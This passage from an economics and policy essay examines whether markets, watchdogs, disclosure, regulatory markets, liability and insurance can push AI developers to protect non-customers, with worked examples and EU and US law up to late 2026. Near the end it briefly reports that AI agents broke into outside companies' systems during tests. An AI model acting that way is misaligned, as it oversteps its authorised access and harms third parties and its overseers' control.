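Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. The paper's main measure of welfare adds profits to what customers gain from their purchases but leaves out the harm that accidents do to those customers, so an amount of training that looks excessive by that measure may still be too little.

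### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders make a more ambitious claim, that one careful developer can make its rivals more careful. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values, meaning that developers should have to compete over whose systems are safest. In the same passage, Anthropic calls reliable and secure systems a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

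Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the idea further in Time's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. Amodei hoped this would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. The introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* describes a race that also includes governments, in which companies and countries build on each other's ideas. So customers are only one source of the pressure, alongside regulators and the developers' own staff.

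OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, as Time notes. This is the best evidence that the race to the top exists, but it doesn't show that customers drove the companies to publish. Governments wanted such policies too, and sixteen companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A rival can also copy a published policy without doing the work behind it, and buyers can read only the policy.

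Amodei's own example of restraint fits poorly with the claim that the market rewards it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he recalled that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the technology was and did not want to start a race. He believed that the delay had "real commercial consequences". In this case a seller with a conscience paid for caution itself, as Shleifer's ethical owners do while they can afford to. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, a kind of promise that costs a developer most when its rivals haven't made it.

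Reputation protects people better when journalists can trace the harm to a named company, as with the hijacked cameras. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn which product the fraudster used, and most people would not recognise its maker's name anyway. Reputation also protects less well against rare catastrophes, because a developer can skimp on safety for years and keep a clean record until the first disaster.

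### Reputation and competition in the laboratory

In theory, competition can discipline sellers even when customers are poor judges of quality. Sandford's *Competition and Endogenous Impatience in Credence-Good Markets* models customers who try a provider, such as a doctor, for a few periods and then decide whether to stay. The more alternatives they have, the fewer bad outcomes they tolerate, so providers work harder.

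Dulleck and colleagues tested reputation and competition in an experiment with 936 students, some of whom played sellers in the car mechanic's position. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller could find out which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only the minor problem, while an expensive one cost 6 points and cured either. A cure was worth 10 points to the buyer. If the buyer stayed out of the market, he and the seller got 1.6 points each.

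The experimenters switched four conditions on or off, which gave 16 versions of the market (a 2×2×2×2 design):

- Liability obliged the seller to provide a treatment that worked.
- Verifiability obliged her to charge for the treatment she had actually provided.
- Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition let buyers choose among four sellers after seeing all their prices.

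The table gives results for seven of the versions. Undertreatment is the share of treated buyers with a serious problem who got the cheap treatment, and efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

| Conditions switched on | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
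| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Competition, reputation and verifiability | 93% | 36% | 46% |

Liability had by far the largest effect. Standard theory predicts that verifiability should work just as well because sellers would set prices that gave them no reason to cheat, but sellers almost never did. Without the other conditions, reputation brought sellers more customers, but sellers treated those customers no better. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have made buyers too trusting.

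Competition cut the average price from 7.1 points to 5.4 and drew in many more buyers. It did not make sellers more honest. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, though the rise was not statistically significant. With both competition and liability, buyers did very well, but sellers cut prices so far that they would have earned more by staying out of the market.

The bottom row of the table gives the strongest support for competition. Adding competition and reputation to verifiability reduced undertreatment from 60% to 36% and nearly tripled efficiency, but efficiency was still only a little over half of what liability achieved by itself. With none of the conditions in place, 27% of sellers still gave the right treatment throughout.

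The experiment overstates how well liability works, because its rules made it impossible for sellers to provide too little, whereas a real victim has to find the culprit and prove the case. It probably also understates the effect of reputation, because buyers knew only how a seller had treated them and could not read reviews or newspapers. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which buyers always found out when a seller had cheated them. Both reputation and competition helped a great deal in those experiments.

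All the victims in these experiments were buyers, and a buyer whose treatment failed found out at the end of the round. In the markets without liability or the other market conditions, buyers came back 57% of the time after a successful treatment and only 32% after being undertreated. The mother who gets the fraudster's call cannot punish the voice-cloning company by taking her business elsewhere, because she was never its customer. Any commercial penalty has to come from other people, who have lost nothing and may not know about the call. Reputation did little for buyers who felt the harm themselves, so it should do even less for her unless somebody makes the harm public.

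### Watchdogs

In Slee's *Happy Shoes II* (2007), buyers would pay $20 more for shoes made by well-paid workers, but they end up with the sweatshop's pair because they can't tell the two apart, which is Akerlof's problem. No buyer will inspect a factory in Bangladesh over a $20 difference in price. But once somebody has inspected it, telling a million buyers what they found can cost little more than telling one. Slee's *Happy Shoes IV* therefore compares activists to consumer magazines, whose research also benefits people who never paid for it.

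*Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) models this idea formally. Two firms sell similar products, and each can choose a harmful production method or a cleaner, more expensive one. Buyers care about the method but cannot observe it, even after buying. An activist may investigate one of the firms and tell buyers what it finds. The threat of a bad report can lead one or both firms to choose the clean method, and a cleanly made product can survive alongside a harmfully made one even though no buyer checks either.

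A simplified example shows why the threat of exposure can be enough. Suppose two AI developers charge the same fixed price, and leaving out a $4 safeguard raises a developer's profit from $10 to $14 per customer. A watchdog will inspect one of them at random, so a developer that leaves out the safeguard has a 50% chance of being exposed. If it would lose a share x of its customers when exposed, its expected profit is 14(1 − x/2) dollars per current customer. That is less than the $10 it would earn with the safeguard if x is above 4/7, or about 57%. When the two products are nearly identical, even buyers who care only slightly about strangers may switch, because they give up almost nothing by doing so. *Strategic Activism in an Uncertain World* (van der Made, 2019) reports a consistent result from Feddersen and Gilligan's model, in which both firms are likely to be clean in some equilibria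 if their products are close substitutes.

This works only if buyers believe the activist. In Feddersen and Gilligan's model, the activist faces no direct penalty for a false report, so buyers will judge its reports by what it hopes to achieve. An activist that wanted people to stop using AI would call every developer careless, and buyers would learn nothing from its reports. One that wants buyers to choose the safer product has a reason to be truthful, since a false accusation could send them to the more harmful one. The activist's aims have to be close enough to the buyers' that it would usually defeat its own purpose by lying, but they don't have to match exactly.

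Mahenc and Volle (2019), in *Watching the Watchers*, cite Feddersen and Gilligan on the danger that a certifier committed to its cause will mislead buyers. In their own model, however, an independent monitor can help even if it makes mistakes. Without monitoring, a careless firm can charge the same high price as a careful one, so buyers can't tell them apart by price and firms break their promises. Auditing makes that imitation riskier, so a high price can become a believable sign of care.

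Feddersen and Gilligan also make the activist unusually powerful, because it investigates for free, reaches every buyer and faces firms that cannot cut their prices in response. Van der Made drops these assumptions. In a dollar version of Van der Made's model, everyone would pay $10 for a harmless product. If they knew it was harmful, they would pay less, with reductions spread evenly from $0 to $10. Without further information, buyers think there is a 20% chance that it is harmful, so the firm charges $8 and everyone buys. If an activist told about 86% of buyers that the product was harmful, the firm could do no better than cut its price to $5, and half of all potential buyers would still buy it. The firm's revenue per potential buyer would fall from $8 to $2.50.

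To avoid a campaign on that scale, the firm would accept up to $7.50 in extra costs to make the product harmless. Without an activist, it would accept only $2. But campaigns are expensive, and neither side knows exactly how much the other will bear, so some firms hold out and keep doing harm. Van der Made also assumes that everyone learns at once when a firm switches to the clean method. It would be harder to see that an AI developer had started looking for fraud on its customers' accounts. The example also assumes generous buyers, half of whom would give up at least $5 of a $10 product's value over harm to others. Only experiments with real buyers can show whether AI customers are as generous.

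Watchdogs may do better when they can appeal to large institutions. Slee observes that the anti-sweatshop movement had its biggest successes at universities. Students could press their university as well as choose their own clothes, and one licensing agent acted for 160 universities, which gave campaigners a single target. Members of a university or government department that buys AI for thousands of people could likewise demand that it choose AI that protects strangers, without each having to find and pay for a safer product.

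Watchdogs can report only on what they can check. Consumer Reports could find out which voice-cloning products lacked a proper consent check by trying them, and AI safety indices now attempt something similar for whole companies. Neither a product test nor an index can easily establish how quickly a company responds to fraud, or how a model will behave after its next update. Publicity can also help the wrong customers. A list of voice-cloning products without consent checks helps caring podcasters avoid those companies, but fraudsters can also use it to choose a product.

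## The case that better information is enough

Some people accept that buyers can't see safeguards but think little else is wrong with the market. In the inequality λ(b + s·h) ≥ c, they would raise λ, the share of a safeguard's value that buyers recognise, and leave the rest to competition. Fully informed buyers who gave strangers a fifth of the weight they gave themselves would pay $5 for the $4 safeguard in the earlier example, so they would still buy it if λ were only 0.8.

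The boldest version of this view holds that nobody even has to make sellers publish anything, because a law against lying will do.

### Why silence looks bad

Suppose four developers sell AI bookkeeping software, and the products differ only in how many mistakes they make. A buyer who knew the error rates would pay $40, $30, $20 and $10 a month for the four products. Each developer knows its own error rate and can prove it at no cost.

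If nobody publishes, buyers pay the average, $25. The two best developers can get more by publishing, so they do. The remaining two products are worth $20 and $10, and buyers who can't tell them apart will pay only $15 for either, so the $20 developer publishes too. Only the worst developer is still silent, and buyers who have followed the reasoning pay it $10. Economists call this unraveling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that a monopolist who cannot lie about quality gains nothing by being vague about it, a result he thought fairly obvious where sellers compete. In his example, a box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six, a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller may as well give the true number, and a law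 requiring him to do so adds nothing to a law against lying.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but not falsify them. Buyers treat anything he withholds with "extreme skepticism", so his best strategy is to tell them everything.

### What the argument needs

Buyers must be able to trust what sellers publish. Grossman's diamond seller can guarantee a stone's weight because anyone can weigh it. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague for anyone to check. A developer's announcement that its model is safe is like the doctor's claim, while a score on a named public test is more like the diamond's weight.

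Publishing must also be cheap. Suppose it costs the bookkeeping developers $12 per customer to prove their error rates. Once the best one has published, the three products without published rates are worth $20 on average. The $30 developer would keep only $18 after paying for the proof, so it stays silent, and the unraveling can stop there. Where proof is expensive, Grossman's substitute is a warranty. A carmaker can promise to pay for breakdowns instead of explaining its engineering, but a buyer has no use for a warranty against a loss that falls on someone else.

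Buyers have to pay attention as well. Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can absorb only some of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer that has run ten safety tests, and whose customers will read about three, would publish its three best scores. A careful reader can infer that the other seven were no better than the lowest of those three, though not how bad they were, while a careless reader infers nothing about them.

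Governments and testing organisations can help inform buyers by punishing false claims, paying for standard tests and summarising the results as a grade. They have much less control over whether buyers care about what the grade measures.

Grossman deals with that condition in a parenthesis. He ranks products by what buyers would pay for them and says that if two would fetch the same price, the buyer is indifferent between them, "so it does not matter to him which is the truth". He could ignore such ties because he was writing about qualities that matter to the buyer, but we should expect ties when the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

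Suppose four voice-cloning companies each sell a product worth $25 a month to a customer, and they cause strangers $0, $10, $20 and $30 of harm per customer. A customer who ignores strangers (s = 0) will pay $25 for any of the products. He may work out that the company that doesn't disclose its harm is the most harmful and still buy from it, because the harm isn't his. That company hasn't lied, and its silence doesn't lose it the customer.

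The argument still works in principle if customers care a little about strangers. If they give strangers a fifth of the weight they give themselves, they will pay $25, $23, $21 and $19 for the four companies' products, or $22 for a product they know nothing about. The harmless company gains $3 by publishing, and if publishing is free the market unravels as before. But if customers give strangers only a hundredth of that weight, the harmless company gains 15 cents. If an audit costs more than that per customer, none of the four companies will publish.

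### When only some buyers can read the certificate

Most real markets fall between complete unraveling and complete ignorance, because only some buyers can follow a technical evaluation. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models competition between two AI firms in such a market.

Each firm offers either a low-quality model or a high-quality one that makes fewer errors. The high-quality model costs more to develop and run, and every user notices that it is slower. Its developer can buy a truthful certificate of quality, and spending more on certification increases the number of users who understand the certificate. The other users see only a slower, more expensive product. Unlike Milgrom's sceptical buyers, they infer nothing from a missing certificate.

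If fewer errors are worth v to a user and the slowness costs him ℓ, the average user will pay this much extra for the better model:

λv − ℓ

Here λ is the share of users who can read the certificate, so it plays much the same role as in the earlier inequality.

A simplified example leaves out the price of the certificate and fixes the share of readers at 30%. Each firm has some users who prefer it for reasons such as familiarity, so both firms can charge $10 above cost when they sell the same low-quality model. Each serves half the market, so each earns $5 per user in the market.

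The better model saves a user $20 a month in errors, costs him $2 in waiting and costs the firm $4 more to run, so it is worth $14 more than the low-quality model. But the average user will pay only 0.3 × 20 − 2 = $4 extra, which just covers the additional running cost. A firm that switched would still serve half the market and earn $5, with nothing extra to cover development. Society would gain $14 for every user the firm served, or $7 per user in the market. So if development costs up to $7 per user, neither firm switches, even though society as a whole would be better off if one did. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

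In Zhang and colleagues' model, the user benefits from the better AI whether or not he can read the certificate. They note that organisations often buy AI whose errors harm someone else, but their model doesn't include this harm. To add it, suppose the better AI is just as slow and expensive, but the $20 benefit now goes to strangers. A user who reads the certificate then values the improvement at s × $20.

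| Who gets the $20 | Who can read the certificate | Extra the average user will pay | Change in the switching firm's profit | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 30% of users | $4 | $0 | $7.00 |
| The user | All users | $18 | +$5.76 | $9.72 |
| Strangers, at a fifth of the weight | All users | $2 | −$0.64 | $6.52 |
| Strangers, at no weight | Any share of users | −$2 | −$1.80 | $5.50 |

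The last two columns are monthly amounts per user in the market, before development costs.

Better information gives firms much more reason to develop a better model when users get the benefit. If everyone could read the certificate, a firm would spend up to $5.76 per user on development, up from nothing. That is still less than the $9.72 society would gain, because the firm can't capture all of the benefit in its price.

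When strangers get the benefit, the firm loses money by switching even if all users read the certificate and give strangers a fifth of the weight they give themselves. That weight would have to reach 0.3 for the firm to break even before development costs. If users ignore strangers altogether, λ drops out of the calculation, and the firm does best to spend nothing on certification. Standard tests, clearer documents and cheaper audits, which Zhang and colleagues expect to make quality more profitable, would then have no effect on sales.

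Zhang and colleagues don't think certificates are always enough, even for harm to users. They find that liability makes low quality harder to sustain because it raises the cost of supplying the worse model, whether or not anyone reads the certificates.

### Letting someone else do the reading

If buyers can't or won't check how a system treats non-customers, a government could require developers to hire somebody who will. This idea, called regulatory markets, appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and Hadfield and Clark (2023) develop it further in *Regulatory Markets*. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would regulate.

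Under the proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes, and every developer in the field must hire one. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, inspects the developer and can penalise it. Developers may switch regulators to get a cheaper or more efficient service. Regulators aren't supposed to compete by being lenient, because one that misses the government's targets can lose its licence.

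Hadfield and Clark divide the work this way because they think governments are poor at inventing technical tests for AI and industry standards bodies should not decide political questions, such as what counts as discrimination. They also want to attract investors and engineers to the business of checking AI, and they don't expect government salaries to do that.

In one example, aimed at biological weapons, a government would set a date by which developers of the most advanced models had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff try to make a model do dangerous things. To get a licence, the company would have to convince a group of experts that its approach gives high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make listed toxins, even under the strongest known attacks. The company would choose its own method, and the experts would judge the result.

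In terms of the inequality, the government supplies the concern for strangers and the private regulator supplies the knowledge. Developers must buy the service, so the proposal goes well beyond giving customers better information. It still relies on a competitive market to find good ways of inspecting AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows that feature for its own plan, in which private bodies would compete to find new methods of governing AI.

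The obvious weakness is that the developer chooses and pays its regulator. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the credit-rating agencies, whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The law shielded the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings, and no government body formally oversaw them. Hadfield and Clark also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed repeated warnings from government inspectors about inadequate oversight. They hope that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies, and that regulators will report rivals who cheat. But they concede that the scheme fails if the government won't fund oversight.

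The scheme also needs enough AI companies for each regulator to have several clients and be at risk of losing them. This is hard to arrange if only two or three companies build a given type of AI. That could be a problem for the most advanced models, where the potential harm to strangers is greatest.

### How to pay an inspector

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, simulate how a government might keep private regulators careful when it can't tell which ones are careful. The simulation has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which tend to copy their most successful peers.

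In the main example, a company that skips safety work develops AI 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60% risk of disaster. A careful regulator has a 60% chance of catching it and slowing it to half the speed of a safe company. A careless regulator never catches anyone but saves one unit of cost. Companies can see whether their regulator is careful, and some learn to behave safely only when it is.

A flat subsidy doesn't help, because careless regulators receive it too. A bounty of, say, 1.2 units for every unsafe company a regulator catches also fails. Companies behave well when they face a careful regulator, so that regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and ends up one unit worse off than a careless one. Regulators therefore stop investing in inspection, and companies go back to skipping safety work. A bigger bounty doesn't fix this, because a careful regulator would still catch nobody.

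Bova and colleagues get better results from Vigilant Incentives. The government pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back if it later finds that an unsafe company got past the regulator. When companies behave safely only under careful inspection, a careful regulator spends one unit on inspection and keeps 0.2, while a careless one loses the whole payment. Careful inspection is therefore more profitable as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost.

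This doesn't keep every regulator careful. If companies drift into behaving safely whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator keeps the full 1.2 units. Regulators then start being careless, and unsafe companies can return.

The simulation also compares private regulators with a government agency that is equally good at detection. The agency prevents more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down where the risk is low and society would gain from faster progress. Private regulators do this less, because inspections that deter no one are unprofitable for them. In the version published in 2024, however, Bova and colleagues find that such overregulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough, so the main advantage they find for private regulators is weakest when outsiders have most to lose. A real agency might be worse at detection than private regulators, as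 Hadfield and Clark expect.

Vigilant Incentives also depend on the government eventually learning what the regulator missed. That is easier after a self-driving car crashes than after a fraudster uses a cloned voice. If nobody traces the fraud to the company that supplied the voice, that company's regulator keeps the subsidy. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must monitor AI companies independently, so it can't leave all inspection to the market.

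### What supporters would have to show

The case for information depends on three assumptions in these models about inspectors and companies. Inspectors must stay honest even when the firms they inspect choose and pay them. Their ratings must also count harm to outsiders, since a car's score for protecting its occupants doesn't measure how badly it would injure a pedestrian. And disclosure has to change what companies do, because a voice-cloning company could accurately report every year that it has no consent check and never add one.

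## The case for making developers pay or comply

If buyers have no motive to protect strangers, better information will not give them one. Supporters of liability and binding rules therefore want the law to give developers a motive, either by making them pay for the harm or by banning them from selling AI without safeguards.

Suppose a developer expects to pay a share k of whatever harm it causes. A safeguard that spares strangers h dollars of harm then also spares the developer k·h dollars in damages, so the developer adds it when

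λ(b + s·h) + k·h ≥ c

If λ = 0, buyers recognise none of the value of the $4 safeguard that saves strangers $20, and the developer breaks even on it at k = 0.2. At k = 0.25, the developer avoids $5 in damages by spending $4. A rival that skips the safeguard saves $4 but owes $5, so it can no longer undercut the developer.

The share k depends on both how likely victims are to win compensation and how much they win. If one victim in four recovers her whole loss, k is 0.25. If only one in twenty does, k is 0.05, and a $4 safeguard saves the developer only $1 in damages, so the developer leaves it out. Liability worked better than anything else in the car-mechanic experiment, but it was enforced perfectly there.

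A minimum standard doesn't depend on k, because it requires the safeguard from every seller.

### What keeps k low

A victim has to know whom to sue, and the mother who gets the fraudster's call usually doesn't. Even when the company is known, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Several firms may also have helped build the product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticizes current law for exposing the employee who approves an agent's last step to liability, but not whoever designed the memory component that caused the error.

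*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, suggests a partial remedy. If the company controlled the system's logs and they are missing or incomplete, a court should count the gap as evidence of a defective design and may require the company to disprove the victim's account. That would at least stop developers from gaining by keeping poor records.

Another problem is that people rarely sue over small losses. If a carelessly developed model costs 200,000 people $30 each, the harm totals $6 million, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $30. Class actions can pool such claims if the victims know they were harmed and have similar complaints.

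Courts are also often reluctant to hold a seller responsible when a customer deliberately uses its product to commit a crime, and the criminal has usually spent the money or disappeared. Blame can shift to the user even when nobody meant any harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that mock jurors shifted blame onto the person using the AI, who usually has less money than the company that deployed it.

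Suppose jurors assign 70% of a $100,000 loss to a user who has $5,000, and 30% to the company. If each pays only its own share, the victim gets $35,000. Under joint and several liability, which the study recommends, she can collect the full sum from the company. But the study limits this proposal to cases where both parties were careless and neither intended the harm, so the proposal wouldn't help the mother.

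Finally, a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up worth $50 million with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $5 billion disaster does $50 million of expected harm a year. It expects to pay at most 1% of its $50 million, or $500,000, so k is 0.01. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. The larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of the harm that a lawsuit can make the company pay for.

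### Testing, approval and liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) ask which rules would correct a developer's choices when nobody knows in advance how much an AI system will harm outsiders. In their model, a single developer decides how novel to make its system. A more novel system is more useful, but its side effects are less predictable. The developer can release the system to everyone at once, or try it on a small group first to learn how much harm it does before deciding whether to release it more widely.

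Suppose a town has 99 households and one developer. The developer's AI system is worth $1,000 to the households altogether, and the developer collects all of that in its price. If the system does $10 of harm to each household and to the developer, the total harm cancels the benefit, so the town would want to withdraw any system that did more harm. The developer counts only the harm to itself, so it would keep selling until that harm reached $1,000.

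Suppose a regulator can see the test results and blocks any system that does more harm than good. The developer can build a cautious system worth $900 that harms nobody, or a bold one worth $1,000 that is equally likely to do no harm or $8 of harm per person. The bold system passes either way, because its worst-case total harm of $800 is less than $1,000. On average it leaves the town with $600, compared with $900 from the cautious system. The developer still builds the bold system, because its own share of the harm averages only $4.

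This is why approval alone fails in the model. The regulator blocks the worst systems, but the developer has no incentive to reduce harm below the limit, and by the time the regulator sees the bold system, nobody has built the cautious one. Mandatory testing alone does even less, because the developer can still sell the system after a bad result.

Full liability solves the problem because a developer that has to compensate the other 99 people bears the whole average harm of $400, so it builds the cautious system. It also tests and withdraws systems exactly when the town would want it to, without needing anyone's approval.

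Guerreiro and colleagues then cap the damages at the developer's revenue. Suppose a $1,000 system has a 10% chance of doing $200 of harm to each of a town's 100 people. The total harm would be $20,000 in the bad case and $2,000 on average, so the town would insist on a test before release. In the bad case, the developer would lose only its $1,000 revenue and suffer its own $200 of harm. Releasing the system untested still earns it $880 on average, so it skips the test.

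After a test, however, capped liability is enough, because a developer that knows damages will take all its revenue gains nothing by selling. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory testing together with liability. Testing keeps the developer from gambling on an untested system, and liability makes it choose the right degree of novelty and then act on the test result. Together they reach the social optimum whenever a test is worth the delay. When it isn't, they come close as long as testing takes up only a small part of the system's life.

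The model used by Guerreiro and colleagues overstates how well testing works, because it assumes that a small trial reveals all the harm. A trial of a voice-cloning product on fifty honest podcasters would reveal nothing about fraud, so testers would have to try to misuse the product as a fraudster would. The researchers admit that measuring external harm is an "arduous task" for which regulators would need expertise and computing power. Their model also includes only one developer, so it can't show whether competition would make firms cheat on the tests.

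### Who should pay for an AI's mistake

If a doctor relies on an AI system's advice and a patient is harmed, the law could make either the doctor or the developer pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares these two options. In its model, the developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, and the doctor can put effort into checking its answer, which catches some errors but not all.

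Charging the doctor for harm to the patient gives the doctor a reason to prevent it, which raises b in the inequality. But if doctors can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, they won't pay extra for it, and the developer invests nothing. If they could see it, charging the doctor would lead both the doctor and the developer to do the right thing. Charging the developer makes it invest regardless of what the doctor can see, but gives the doctor less reason to check.

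With the numbers De Chiara and colleagues use to illustrate their model, the better choice depends on how good the AI already is:

| AI's starting accuracy | Who pays for harm | Does the doctor check? | AI's final accuracy | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Doctor | Yes | 80% | 1.2% |
| 80% | Developer | No | 86% | 4.2% |
| 95% | Doctor | No | 95% | 1.5% |
| 95% | Developer | No | 99% | 0.3% |

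While the AI is mediocre, the doctor's checking protects patients better than extra investment by the developer would. Once the AI is so good that even a liable doctor wouldn't check it, only the developer's investment protects patients, so the developer should pay. The model therefore implies that liability should move towards developers as AI improves.

A compromise would hold the developer liable only if the doctor had checked the advice. Doctors would then check too often, to protect themselves, and a court would need proof that they had checked. De Chiara and colleagues also discuss an earlier result by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier that fits the fraud case better. If users can afford to pay damages and can see how safe a product is, they alone should be liable for harming others. If they can't pay, it may be best to make the manufacturer pay the shortfall. When a fraudster has vanished,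 the shortfall is almost all of the damages.

Companies can also agree between themselves who pays for harm. Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI produced, and De Chiara and colleagues think such a promise can commit a developer to preventing infringement. Conversely, a provider that becomes liable may pass the cost on to its customers through higher fees, which Tsoy finds similar to leaving the travel agencies liable. These arrangements change which firm pays, but they give an injured third party no new claim.

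### Four ways to move the cost

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, though in product cases the victim usually still has to show a defect. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Compulsory insurance requires the developer to hold a policy large enough to pay victims, and a minimum standard sets in advance the safeguards it must have.

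| Rule | What a court or regulator has to observe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The harm, its size, and that the product caused it | Victims can't trace the harm, or the developer can't pay |
| Negligence | All of that, plus the care taken and the care that was reasonable | The court misjudges the technology or overlooks precautions it can't see |
| Compulsory insurance | That each developer holds a valid policy; the insurer judges the risk | Insurers refuse cover, or charge careful and careless developers alike |
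| Minimum standard | Before any harm, that the product has the safeguard | The standard is wrong, out of date or easy to satisfy on paper |

In the running example, a court applying negligence would find against a developer that left out the $4 safeguard, because it costs less than the $21 of loss it prevents. This test works well for a consent check, which anyone can see, but badly for the number of engineers looking for fraud, because the court would have to know how many were enough. Under negligence, victims also bear the harm that remains after reasonable precautions, so the price of the product never includes it.

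The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in a 1984 paper that liability works better when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, while regulation works better when firms couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers tend to know more than regulators, but they may be unable to pay for a disaster and may escape being sued for a fraud, which is an argument for using both liability and regulation.

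Insurance helps compensate victims when a developer can't pay. If the $50 million start-up had to carry $1 billion of cover, victims of the $5 billion disaster would recover about a fifth of their losses instead of a hundredth. But insurance makes the start-up more careful only if the insurer charges less for better safeguards. An insurer can't do that if it can't tell careful developers from careless ones, just as Akerlof's car buyers couldn't tell good cars from bad.

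*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes making developers' liability to outsiders strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, the developer would pay damages only up to a ceiling, and no other firm would be liable. Many countries have similar rules for nuclear power. The ceiling makes the risk insurable, but the developer has no financial reason to worry about losses above it.

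Existing insurance policies cover some AI harm. According to the same paper, a general liability policy might cover an injury caused by an AI agent inside a physical product, and a technology errors-and-omissions policy might cover a claim over a negligently built agent. In December 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far.

Some insurers were already limiting their coverage of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began in 2025 to sell a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers companies sued because their AI tools perform worse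 than expected. Such policies are voluntary, and a voice-cloning company that expects no lawsuits has little reason to buy one.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, and an injured person can claim compensation without having bought it. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from either one.

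The directive also makes claims easier to prove. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that if a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, a court may accept proof that the defect or link was likely. That should raise k for injuries involving complicated software. A producer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence.

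The directive does little for the mother in the voice-cloning case, because she lost money. Under it, a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). A pedestrian injured by a defective self-driving car has a claim under the directive, but the mother has to rely on other national law.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault for a wider range of damage. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the new act to cover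 testing and development too. This became a practical concern when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, before there was a finished product to call defective. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they published enough about their models. A Rhode Island bill of the same year addressed non-customers most directly. It would have made developers liable to people who weren't users when a model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a person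 did it. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had still not regulated AI by November 2026, though the Democrats who had just won control stressed the need to do so.

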